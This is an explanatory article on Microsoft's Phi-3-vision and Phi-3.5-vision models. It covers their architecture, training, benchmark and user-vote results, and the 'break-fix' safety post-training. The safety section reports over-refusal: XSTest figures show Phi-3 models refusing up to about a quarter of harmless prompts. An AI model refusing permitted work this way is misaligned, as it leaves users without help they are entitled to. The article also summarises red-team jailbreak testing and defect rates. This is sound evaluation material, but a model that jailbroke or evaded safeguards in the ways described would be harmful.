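# Microsoft's Phi-3-vision: a small image-and-text model and its safety training

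## What is Phi-3-vision, and how was it built?

Phi-3-vision is a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Microsoft announced it on 21 May 2024 at Build, its annual developer conference. The model has 4.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Microsoft intended it to run on modest hardware and do jobs such as reading text in pictures, interpreting charts and tables, and answering questions about photographs. At the launch, Microsoft claimed that it outperformed larger models from Anthropic and Google on visual reasoning and chart reading. The company also said that its safety training and testing had made the whole Phi-3 family ready to use off the shelf.

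Developers could try the model that day on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, or download it from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, where its full name is Phi-3-vision-128k-instruct. Microsoft's model card, *Phi-3-vision-128k-instruct*, which documents the download, gives the licence as MIT. This licence permits almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice stays attached. Phi-3-vision is an open-weights model, meaning Microsoft published the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model on their own machine or retrain it. A company that serves a model only from its own computers can add filters later or switch the model off. Microsoft can't do either for copies of Phi-3-vision that people have already downloaded, so those copies have only the safety training they came with and whatever protection a developer adds.

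### The case for small models

The Phi series is based on the idea that better training text can partly make up for a model's smaller size. Language models improve fairly predictably as they get larger and train on more data, a pattern known as scaling laws. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) argues that these laws assume a fixed source of data, and that large language models make this assumption unnecessary. A large model can pick out the web pages with the most educational value and write new, textbook-like material (synthetic data). The report says that Phi-2, an earlier model trained this way, matched models 25 times its size.

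Phi-3-mini, the 3.8-billion-parameter language model inside Phi-3-vision, follows the same recipe. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens. A token is a unit of text or image content that the model processes, and in text it is usually a word or part of one. Training began mostly with web pages, to teach general knowledge and language. It then moved to a more strictly filtered selection of those pages mixed with synthetic text, to teach reasoning and specialised skills. The filtering was partly meant to remove information that a small model should not have to remember. For example, the researchers say the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day might be good training data for a very large model, but it takes up capacity that a small one needs for reasoning.

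This choice sacrifices factual knowledge. The researchers acknowledged that Phi-3-mini does poorly on trivia questions because it cannot store enough facts, and they suggested pairing it with a search engine. Some test results also improved much less from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 billion to 7 billion, which the researchers took as a possible sign that their data mixture did not yet suit the larger size.

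### From picture to tokens

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, so a picture has to be turned into a sequence too. Phi-3-vision does this with an image encoder, a connector and a projector, which sit in front of Phi-3-mini. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The version in Phi-3-vision accepts only squares of 336 × 336 pixels. Shrinking a scanned page to that size would make most of its text illegible, so Microsoft adopted dynamic cropping, which cuts a large picture into blocks that the encoder can process one by one. The technique comes from an earlier vision-language model, InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD.

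Microsoft's image-processing code, which a user has copied to Hugging Face as *phi3_vision_128k / image_processing_phi3_v.py*, divides each picture into blocks of 336 × 336 pixels. For a wide or square picture, it uses as many columns as it can while keeping the picture's proportions and staying within a set number of blocks. The limit is 16 in a settings file on Hugging Face that loads Phi-3-vision's image processor. The code then resizes the picture so that each column is 336 pixels wide, adds white strips above and below until the height is also a multiple of 336, and cuts the result into blocks. It turns a tall picture on its side before these steps and turns it back afterwards. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot, for example, becomes five columns and three rows. A square picture of any size becomes a 4 × 4 grid measuring 1344 × 1344 pixels, so the code enlarges a small square icon to the same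 dimensions as a detailed scan. Finally, the code shrinks the whole picture into one extra 336 × 336 block to give the model an overview.

The encoder divides each block into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. That makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches, and the encoder produces a list of 1,024 numbers for each. The code that vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, uses for Phi-3-vision shows what happens next:

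1. It merges every 2 × 2 group of neighbouring patches into one list of 4,096 numbers. This cuts each block from 576 items to 144.
2. It puts a separator at the end of each row of items, which preserves the picture's layout once the rows become one long line, and another separator between the detailed blocks and the overview.
3. It passes every item through a small two-layer network, which converts the 4,096 numbers into 3,072, the width that Phi-3-mini uses for its own tokens.

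The two-layer network is the projector. Microsoft's model card does not define the "connector", which may be the merging step, the separators or both. Based on the dimensions in the code, the projector has about 22 million parameters, or half of one percent of the model's total. Nearly all the rest come from two networks that already existed, the encoder with about 0.3 billion parameters and Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion. After the projector, Phi-3-mini processes the image tokens together with the prompt's text and writes its answer one token at a time.

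The number of tokens that a picture uses follows from the grid:

$$\text{tokens} = (\text{rows} \times \text{columns} + 1) \times 144 + (\text{rows} + 1) \times 12 + 1$$

The first term counts the merged patches in all the blocks plus the overview, the second counts the separators at the ends of rows, and the final 1 is the separator before the overview. For a 1344 × 1344 picture, this gives 17 × 144 + 5 × 12 + 1 = 2,509 tokens, and the vLLM code gives the same total. The formula also appears in Microsoft's own repository. A user named mber proposed adding brackets to it there, in *Fix number of image tokens*, but the brackets don't change the result because the code has already made both sides of the picture multiples of 336.

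Phi-3-vision's context window, the amount of material it can handle at once, is 128K, or 131,072 tokens. A picture of the largest square size takes up 1.9 percent of the window, and the screenshot, at 2,353 tokens, takes up slightly less. About 50 such pictures would fit, but Microsoft states on the model's Azure page, *Phi-3-vision-128k-instruct* (2024), that the model supports only one image per conversation. In practice, almost all of the window was therefore available only for text.

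### Training on images, then on answers

Microsoft trained Phi-3-vision between February and April 2024. According to the model card, training took 1.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The training data totaled 500 billion tokens of text and images, about 15 percent as many tokens as were used for Phi-3-mini. It included filtered public documents, pages that mix text with pictures, synthetic textbook-like text, and newly made images of charts, tables, diagrams and slides. The charts and slides fit the office work Microsoft intended the model to do.

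In this stage, the model was trained to predict the next token. After each prediction, training computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Microsoft computed the loss only on text tokens, so the model used image tokens as context but never had to predict them. This is sensible for a model that only produces text, but it also means the model learned about a picture only what helped it predict the accompanying text.

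After this stage, a model can continue a document but is not yet a dependable assistant, so Microsoft added two further kinds of training. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts with good answers. Microsoft's multimodal (image-and-text) examples came to about 15 billion tokens, or 3 percent of the amount in the main stage. SFT teaches a model to imitate good answers but doesn't directly show it which answers are bad.

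Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, supplies this. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The loss to minimise is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

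Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The term π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT. Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The function σ turns the difference between the two into a number between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly that difference counts, and 𝔼 is the average over all the pairs.

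The model and its copy start out identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1, a common choice, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor.

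Microsoft's researchers say they used DPO to steer Phi-3-mini away from unwanted behaviour, with examples of that behaviour as the rejected answers. For Phi-3-vision, they included safety examples in both SFT and DPO, which they call safety post-training. The launch announcement instead referred to reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method in which a separate model scores the answers. The technical report names DPO, which works towards the same goal without a scoring model.

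### What Phi-3.5-vision changed

Microsoft released a retrained version, Phi-3.5-vision, on 20 August 2024, according to its Azure page, *Phi-3.5-vision instruct (128k)* (2024). The size, main components, context window and MIT licence stayed the same. The main change was that the model could now take several images at once, including video frames. In the model card, *Phi-3.5-vision-instruct*, Microsoft said it made this change in response to customer feedback, and gave comparing images and summarising slides or video clips as typical uses. It added short video clips and pairs of similar images to the training data to teach these skills. It also reported modest gains on most single-image tests.

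This was a new training run, which used 256 of Nvidia's older A100 processors for six days in July and August 2024. It took 36,864 processor-hours, twice the 18,432 used for Phi-3-vision. The difference probably reflects the hardware more than any extra training, because an A100 is considerably slower than the H100s used for Phi-3-vision, and Microsoft gives the same 500 billion tokens for both models. The cutoff date for the training text remained 15 March 2024.

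The number of tokens each image uses matters more when the model takes several at once. The new model's settings file, *Phi-3.5-vision-instruct / preprocessor_config.json* on Hugging Face, limits a picture to four blocks by default, which reduces a square picture from 2,509 tokens to 757. Microsoft's sample code has the model summarise a deck of 19 slides. If the slides are widescreen, the deck takes up about 11 percent of the context window with four blocks per slide and about 34 percent with 16. Using four blocks loses detail, because they hold a quarter of the pixels that 16 do. Microsoft recommends four blocks for several images and 16 for a single one. At the default setting, the model gets a much coarser picture of a single dense page than Phi-3-vision would have.

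### Retirement, successors and continued use

Phi-3.5-vision lasted about a year on Azure. Microsoft labelled it a legacy model on 9 June 2025, closed it to new deployments on 30 June and retired it on 30 August, when existing deployments also stopped working. Both intervals were shorter than Microsoft's stated minimums of 30 days as a legacy model and 90 days as a deprecated one. GitHub (2025), which Microsoft owns, dropped the model from its catalogue that September. Both companies suggested Phi-4-mini-instruct as the replacement, even though it handles only text. Phi-3-vision does not appear in Microsoft's list of retired models, and its Azure page gives no retirement date.

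The closer successor is Phi-4-multimodal, from 2025. In June 2026, Microsoft still listed it as generally available, with no retirement date. A larger vision model followed on 4 March 2026, again with open weights and an MIT licence. According to its model card, Microsoft's *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026), it replaces CLIP with a newer encoder, SigLIP-2, and has a context window of 16,384 tokens, an eighth of Phi-3-vision's. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) call it compact in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, although its 15 billion parameters are more than three times as many as Phi-3-vision's.

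The retirements on Azure and GitHub did not affect copies people had already downloaded, and the weights remained on Hugging Face. In June 2026, the site showed 224,895 monthly downloads of Phi-3-vision. In August 2026, a year after Azure retired Phi-3.5-vision, it showed 1,094,411 monthly downloads of that model. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so these figures are not counts of users. Other developers have also built on Phi-3.5-vision. A configuration file on Hugging Face lists it as the base of VLM2Vec, a model that converts images and text into numerical form for tasks such as search.

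## Did it really match larger models?

On Microsoft's own tests, Phi-3-vision beat several larger models, with its biggest leads in reading charts and answering school science questions. But it came last when users compared its answers with those of other models without knowing which model wrote each one. Part of the difference comes from how Microsoft asked the questions, and more probably comes from the narrow range of skills the benchmarks test.

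### Microsoft's nine benchmarks

In May 2024, Microsoft published Phi-3-vision's scores on nine public benchmarks alongside those of six other models. The table shows three of the six: Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku (the smallest model in the Claude 3 family), Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V Turbo. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Phi-3-vision | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 1.0 Pro | GPT-4V Turbo |
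|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | College-level questions in many subjects | 40.4 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 55.5 |
| MMBench | Multiple-choice questions on perception and reasoning | 80.5 | 62.4 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| ScienceQA | School science questions | 90.8 | 72.0 | 79.7 | 75.7 |
| MathVista | Mathematical reasoning about pictures | 44.5 | 33.2 | 35.0 | 47.5 |
| InterGPS | Geometry problems | 38.1 | 32.1 | 28.6 | 41.0 |
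| AI2D | Science diagrams | 76.7 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 74.7 |
| ChartQA | Questions about charts | 81.4 | 59.3 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 70.9 | 62.7 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| POPE | Whether a named object is in the picture | 85.8 | 74.4 | 84.2 | 83.7 |

Phi-3-vision beat GPT-4V Turbo on five benchmarks and trailed it on four. Its largest leads were 19.1 points on ChartQA and 15.1 on ScienceQA. Its largest deficit was 15.1 points on MMMU, which depends heavily on subject knowledge. That fits Microsoft's admission that Phi-3-mini is too small to store many facts. Phi-3-vision beat both Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro on every benchmark except MMMU.

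The other three models had open weights and 7 to 10 billion parameters. Phi-3-vision beat them too, except on POPE, where two versions of LLaVA, a vision-language model, scored a little over one point higher. Microsoft's launch claim about visual reasoning and chart reading holds on these figures.

### How the prompts affected the scores

Microsoft produced all these scores on its internal testing system. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives the test conditions in its August 2024 version, which covers Phi-3.5-vision. The scores for Haiku, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the open models are the same as in the May version, so the test conditions probably were too.

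The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples, and told each model to pick one letter from a list of options or to answer with a single word or phrase. The picture came before the text, except on MMMU, and Microsoft did not resize or otherwise prepare it. The researchers took this format from earlier tests of LLaVA. They wanted to imitate ordinary users, who don't know special prompting techniques, and they acknowledged that their figures could differ from published ones as a result.

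That reason is only partly convincing. Ordinary users don't tune their prompts, but they rarely insist on a one-word answer either. The format leaves no room for written working, which often helps with multi-step questions. It also favours models that have had a lot of practice at short answers, so the comparison isn't neutral even though every model gets the same prompt.

MMMU scores can depend heavily on the test conditions. *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists 50.2 for Haiku and 47.9 for Gemini's vision model, where Microsoft measured 40.7 and 42.0. Phi-3-vision is level with Haiku on Microsoft's figures but almost 10 points behind on *WILDVISION*'s. But Microsoft's system gave Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, a higher score (39.0 rather than 35.9), and GPT-4V's score hardly differed.

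The same problem affects ChartQA, the benchmark where Phi-3-vision did best against GPT-4V Turbo. In *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension*, Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested the three commercial rivals with two other kinds of prompt. They instructed the models either to reason step by step before answering or to write a short Python program to calculate the answer.

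| ChartQA score | Microsoft's short answers | Step-by-step reasoning | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59.3 | 44.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 58.0 | 72.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4V | 62.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |

Haiku's score changed by 26 points depending on the prompt. Gemini did badly when it answered by writing programs, mainly because about 35 percent of them would not run. Each rival's better result here was 8 to 15 points above the figure Microsoft reported for it. None reached Phi-3-vision's 81.4, but its lead shrank from 19–23 points to 9–11. Since the prompt matters this much, even those better results may understate what the rivals could do.

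### Charts beyond ChartQA

Islam and colleagues copied Microsoft's ChartQA score for Phi-3-vision, but they ran the model themselves on other chart tasks, where its results were less impressive.

Phi-3-vision was competitive with the commercial models at fact-checking, where a model decides whether a chart supports a statement. It scored 66.8, 70.8 and 70.9 on three test sets, while the commercial models scored between 61.4 and 73.5. Its written summaries of charts were about as close to the reference summaries as GPT-4V's, but less close than Haiku's and Gemini's. Closeness was measured with BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases and is therefore a weak measure of whether a summary is correct.

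Phi-3-vision did far worse at turning a chart back into a table of data. On a measure that compares only the numbers, it scored 78.3, against 81.5 to 95.8 for the commercial models. On a second measure, which also checks that each number belongs to the right row and column, it scored 6.6, against 50.7 for Haiku and 62.0 for GPT-4V. The model apparently found most of the numbers but either attached them to the wrong labels or laid out its tables in a way that the scoring could not match. Either fault would matter to a developer extracting data from charts.

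### What changed with Phi-3.5-vision

In August 2024, Phi-3.5-vision scored higher than its predecessor on seven of the nine benchmarks. According to Microsoft, its scores rose to 43.0 on MMMU, 81.9 on MMBench and 72.0 on TextVQA. The other four gains were 1.4 points or less. It scored lower on two mathematics benchmarks, falling from 44.5 to 43.9 on MathVista and from 38.1 to 36.3 on InterGPS.

Competing models had also improved by then. InternVL2-4B, an open model of about the same size, beat Phi-3.5-vision on five of the nine benchmarks, including MathVista by almost 10 points. GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model, beat Phi-3.5-vision on seven but trailed it on ScienceQA and on ChartQA, where Phi-3.5-vision scored 81.8 and GPT-4o scored 64.0.

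Microsoft added two tests for the model's new ability to handle several images. BLINK has 14 visual tasks that people find quick and easy, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera. Phi-3.5-vision scored 57.0 overall, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 56.5 and below GPT-4o's 63.2. Two tasks raised its overall score considerably. It scored 92.4 at detecting fake images and 87.2 at matching artistic styles, while no other model in the comparison got above 75.8 on either. Its simple average on the other 12 tasks was 52.1, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55.4.

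The other test, VideoMME, asks questions about videos. Phi-3.5-vision scored 50.8, close to InternVL2-4B's 49.9 but well below the 62.3 of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's smaller commercial model. Phi-3.5-vision's score fell from 60.8 on videos under two minutes to 43.8 on those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* explains that Microsoft gave every model the same 16 frames from each video because OpenAI's models on Azure accepted no more. This removed the advantage of models that could take in more frames.

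### What users preferred

Unlike benchmarks like these, which have fixed answers, Vision Arena measures which answers people prefer. It is the image section of Chatbot Arena, a website where a user uploads a picture, asks a question and sees replies from two anonymous models. The user votes for one reply, calls it a tie or marks both as bad.

*The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) gave the first ranking in June 2024, based on 17,429 votes cast over two weeks. It covered nine models, from GPT-4o with a score of 1226 down to Claude 3 Haiku with 1000, but neither Phi model.

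The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their contests. Each model has a score, s, and the gap between two scores determines how likely one is to beat the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

The site calculates the set of scores that best fits all the votes together, then repeats the calculation on random resamples of the votes to estimate a margin of error. Because the fit uses every vote, the site can compare two models that were never paired with each other, as long as both were paired with some of the same models.

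The June announcement prints this formula with e, about 2.718, in place of 10, which would make any gap in scores imply a win rate much closer to 50 percent. The e appears to be a mistake. Lu and colleagues, who modelled their own voting site on Chatbot Arena, give the formula with 10, and the votes fit that version better. In 2024 data from *VisionArena*, GPT-4o led Phi-3-vision by 335 points, which implies an 87 percent win rate with base 10 and 70 percent with base e. According to the paper's supplement, GPT-4o won 97 percent of the contests between them that did not end in a tie.

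By 13 March 2026, the ranking covered 102 models and 694,202 votes. Arena (2026) put the two Phi models in the last two places, with Phi-3.5-vision on 921±16 and Phi-3-vision on 883±18. Claude 3 Haiku, which Phi-3-vision had beaten on eight of Microsoft's nine benchmarks, was 91st on 1002±12. Its lead of 119 points over Phi-3-vision implies this win rate:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-119/400}} \approx 0.66$$

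Users would therefore prefer Haiku's answer about two times in three, counting a tie as half a win. If the errors in the two scores are independent, that share could range from roughly 64 to 69 percent. If the rating formula used base e instead of base 10, the same lead would imply only 57 percent. The retraining helped, since Phi-3.5-vision's 38-point lead over its predecessor implies it would win about 55 percent of the time.

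The Phi models came last, but most of the models on the list are much larger. InternVL2-4B is a fairer comparison because it is similar in size. It did only modestly better with users, scoring 959±12, just above the Phi models.

### Why the votes and the benchmarks disagree

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) released 30,000 of the site's contests between 17 models, which can be used to check several explanations. Phi-3-vision was in 663 of them, the fewest of any model, and ranked last overall. It was never compared directly with the three models ranked just above it, so its position relative to them depends entirely on results against shared opponents.

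Voters do reward style. When the researchers added features such as length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, length had by far the largest effect. It mattered more than twice as much for image captions as for homework questions, probably because most models can describe a picture adequately, so voters choose on presentation. Phi-3-vision seems to have written the shortest answers of the 17 models, averaging 318 tokens. But Haiku's averaged only about 342, so length can explain little of the gap between the two.

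Refusals are another possible cause of Phi-3-vision's last-place ranking. It appears to have declined to answer in about 20 percent of cases, more often than any other model. But it still ranked last when Chou and colleagues removed every contest in which either model refused.

Phi-3-vision came last even on questions that required reading text and on those about diagrams, the skills behind its best benchmark results. So the site's many requests for captions, jokes and stories, which Microsoft's benchmarks do not cover, don't account for its position either. A model can do well on ChartQA by giving the right number, but someone who uploads a diagram may want it explained.

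Phi-3-vision probably lost some votes because about 38 percent of the contests were in languages other than English, and Microsoft trained it mainly on English and intended it for use in English. But it was also last in the English-only ranking. Its best position in any language was 15th, in Vietnamese, based on fewer than 100 votes.

The voters were reasonably reliable. Four PhD students judged 516 of the contests, and the scores calculated from their choices correlated closely with those from users' votes (0.88). Users and students agreed on 72 percent of the contests that neither called a tie, compared with 77 percent agreement among the students. But votes only show which answer users preferred, and users may not notice a factual error in a fluent answer.

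The remaining explanation is that Phi-3-vision's training resembled the benchmarks. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on seven other open models trained on questions from ChartQA or a similar benchmark. They took 174 benchmark questions and wrote new ones about the same charts. Most of the open models did much worse on the new questions, and one model's score fell from 63.2 to 28.7 percent. Scores for commercial models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the training and test questions were too alike, so high scores overstated how well the open models answered questions about charts in general.

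Phi-3-vision was not in that experiment, so the evidence about it is indirect. Microsoft says the training data included datasets for understanding charts and tables, but it doesn't say whether ChartQA's training questions were among them. Using those questions would be legitimate, because benchmark designers publish them for training, but it would give Phi-3-vision an advantage over any model that had not trained on them. It would also fit the model's very high ChartQA score and very low score for turning charts into tables. The most likely explanation for the gap is therefore that Microsoft's benchmarks mostly measured short answers to familiar kinds of question, which Phi-3-vision had learned to give well, while users wanted full answers to a much wider range of requests.

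### How later small models compare

Small models have since come much closer to the large models of 2024 in users' votes. In Arena's March 2026 ranking, Molmo 2 8B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, scored 1110±20. GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model line that Microsoft used as its strongest comparison in May 2024, scored 1113±11, a difference well within the margin of error. Molmo 2 8B has about twice as many parameters as Phi-3-vision and scored 227 points higher, which implies that users would prefer its answers to Phi-3-vision's about 79 percent of the time.

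## How did the break-fix cycle work, and what did it achieve?

Microsoft's main account of the Phi-3 family's safety training, *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024), covers only text models. The July version covered Phi-3-mini, Phi-3-small and Phi-3-medium, which have 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The August version added Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3.5-MoE, a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Phi-3-mini is the language model inside Phi-3-vision, but its results don't carry over to the vision model, which had further training and can receive a harmful request as a picture.

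In the "break-fix" cycle the paper describes, Microsoft trained a model, had a red team (testers who try to make a model misbehave) look for faults, and used what they found to train it again. After several rounds, the models produced about 75 percent less harmful content in response to the red team's prompts. This is good evidence that the safety training worked, but it doesn't show that more than one round was necessary.

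### The five stages

Each round had five stages:

1. The training team assembled safety data. It started with public datasets and improved them, for example by having GPT-4 write new answers. It also made its own examples to fix problems that the red team had reported.
2. It mixed this data with ordinary training examples and used the mixture in both SFT and DPO.
3. It measured the resulting models' safety and general quality, and chose release candidates, the versions good enough to consider publishing.
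4. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the training team, tried to make the candidates produce harmful content.
5. Microsoft used both sets of results to decide which weaknesses the next round should address.

Within this loop, the training team repeated stages 2 and 3 with different mixtures of data before it sent a model to the red team.

The paper does not follow any one weakness from discovery to repair, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the red team reports that a candidate too readily writes phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. The training team collects similar requests and writes a good answer to each, such as a refusal with an offer to explain how to recognise phishing. These become examples for SFT. For DPO, the team pairs each good answer with the email the candidate wrote, which serves as the rejected answer.

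The team then trains several new candidates with different amounts of this data. One still writes phishing emails, while another refuses even to help a company teach its staff to spot them. The team picks a third that avoids both faults, checks that its general quality hasn't dropped, and returns it to the red team, which repeats its phishing tests along with all the others. The next round addresses any faults the red team finds.

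### How the red team tested the models

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. The team only looks for risks, and the people who build each product have to fix them, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. For Phi-3, the testers played both an untrained user who simply asked for harmful content and a moderately skilled user who tried to get past the model's refusals with publicly known methods. They tried single prompts and longer conversations as each user, which made four scenarios.

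The team ran much of this testing on PyRIT, an open-source toolkit it had built. PyRIT sends batches of prompts to a model, records the answers and has another model score them. It can also use a language model to play the user throughout a conversation. People checked and corrected the automatic scores, and conducted the moderately skilled user's conversations by hand.

The operation took six weeks, according to *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024). The team used more than a thousand prompts in 15 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, cybersecurity and election information. It also tested candidates for the vision model, but *PyRIT* reports no results for them.

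Haider and colleagues chose the two users to cover the most common ways people might get harmful content from a model. This choice leaves out expert attackers and anyone who retrains a downloaded copy. Both matter more for a model with open weights, because Microsoft can't see what people do with their copies.

### The 75 percent fall

Haider and colleagues measured the overall effect by giving the red team's prompts to models from before the safety training and to models that had been through several rounds of it. Harmful content fell by 75 percent on average across the categories of harm.

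The published chart shows seven of the 15 categories. Lopez Munoz and colleagues reprint it and explain that the results come from Phi-3-mini. They report a significant fall in every category. Because the red team wrote its prompts to draw out harmful answers, both papers warn that the rates in the chart are higher than ordinary users would see. The size of the fall is therefore more informative than the rates.

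### Defect rates in simulated conversations

The training team had its own automatic test, in which GPT-4 played a hostile user over several turns. GPT-4 also graded the model's answers from 0 (no harm) to 7 (severe harm). Microsoft reported the results as defect rates, the share of answers graded at or above a set level:

$$\text{DR-}x = \frac{\text{number of answers with severity} \geq x}{\text{number of answers}}$$

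Suppose ten answers get the grades 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5. DR-1 is 30 percent because three answers show some harm (a grade of 1 or higher), and DR-3 is 10 percent because only one has a grade of 3 or higher. Microsoft used DR-1 for some tests and DR-3 for others, so the rates below can be compared across a row but not always down a column. All are percentages, and lower is better.

| Test | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
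|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing protected content (DR-1) | 24.0 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 56.2 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| Continuing harmful text (DR-3) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Summarising harmful text (DR-3) | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 22.3 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| Jailbreaks (DR-1) | 12.3 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 13.0 |

Protected content means other people's books, news articles, recipes and songs. Jailbreaks are attempts to make a model abandon the rules it learned in safety training. Haider and colleagues describe the Phi-3 models as better than or comparable to their rivals, which is fair. All three Phi-3 models had lower defect rates than every rival on the first two tests, though Llama 3 was best at summarising harmful text and Gemma beat Phi-3-mini on jailbreaks. A fifth test measured whether answers kept to the information in the prompt. Phi-3-mini scored 0.60 on a scale from 0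 (best) to 4 (worst), while Llama 3 did better with 0.33.

The comparison somewhat favours Microsoft's models, because the training team used these same tests to choose between release candidates and the rivals' developers could not use them.

The gains over Phi-2, which almost never refused a harmful request, were also uneven. Phi-2's rate for continuing harmful text was 2.9 percent, four times Phi-3-mini's. But the two models had the same rate for protected content, and Phi-2's jailbreak rate was only slightly higher, at 15.0 percent.

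The smallest of the three Phi-3 models had the highest defect rate on jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that the larger models generally followed instructions better and suggested that this might also make a model easier to jailbreak, but the defect rates don't show that pattern.

Microsoft also ran two public tests, ToxiGen and DecodingTrust, which mostly measure whether a model can recognise harmful or biased material, so they are weaker evidence about what it will write. All three Phi-3 models beat Mistral and Gemma on ToxiGen, but no model was consistently ahead on DecodingTrust.

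### Refusing harmless questions

A model can lower its defect rates by refusing more questions, including harmless ones. This problem is called over-refusal or exaggerated safety, and *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for it. The test has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about the best way to gut a fish. Another 200 are unsafe versions of these, made with small edits. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) becomes one about killing a person.

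Microsoft reported the results as refusal rates, which convert to these counts:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 193 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 | 31 |
| Gemma 7B | 191 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 163 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 2 |

Phi-3-mini failed to refuse 50 unsafe prompts and refused almost a quarter of the safe ones. Llama 3 refused 13 more of the unsafe prompts and 52 fewer of the safe ones.

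Haider and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. This fits most of the table, but Llama 3's results show that Phi-3-mini had room to improve on both. Haider and colleagues also describe Llama 3 as only slightly better than Phi-3-medium. That understates the difference, since Phi-3-medium refused five times as many harmless prompts as Llama 3 and five fewer harmful ones.

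Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to models reacting too strongly to particular words. A cycle that keeps adding examples of refusals could plausibly make this worse. Microsoft gives no XSTest results from before the safety training, so it isn't clear how many of Phi-3-mini's 58 mistaken refusals came from the cycle. Röttger and colleagues included XSTest's unsafe prompts mainly to catch models that answer everything, and they warn against treating those prompts as a full safety test.

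### Other languages

Microsoft safety-trained Phi-3.5 only in English, although the models were meant to work in many languages. The red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Bullwinkel and colleagues were surprised by how well its refusals and its resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other three languages. They said more research was needed on how well this holds for languages with less training text.

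In automatic tests, Phi-3.5-MoE's defect rate for continuing harmful text was 0.4 percent in English and between 0.7 and 1.7 percent in seven other languages. In a separate automatic test with about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, it refused about 87 percent in French, German and Spanish, but only 71 percent in Japanese and 66 percent in Chinese. Mistral-Nemo, a rival model with 12 billion parameters, had a similar drop in Japanese and Chinese, so the cause is probably not specific to Microsoft's training.

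### Was repetition necessary?

Haider and colleagues write that repeated rounds were "necessary" to find and reduce a realistic range of risks, and that a single round would not have been enough. The 75 percent fall can't show this, because it is the difference between a model with several rounds of safety training and one with none. One round might have achieved most of it. A direct test would train a second model in a single round, on a similar amount of safety data, and compare the two. The paper doesn't report such a test, the results of individual rounds, or the number of rounds.

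The 75 percent figure might also overstate how well the models handle new requests. The training team made new data in response to the red team's findings, and Microsoft then measured progress on the red team's prompts. Haider and colleagues don't say that they kept those prompts out of the training data, so it may have included close copies. This is less of a worry because the red team worked independently, and its categories of harm were not necessarily the ones in the training data.

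The harmful answers that remained are also hard to judge. The red team ran the same tests on Gemma, Mixtral and Llama 3, but the paper leaves out the results, so readers can't tell whether Phi-3-mini was safer or less safe than those models on these prompts.

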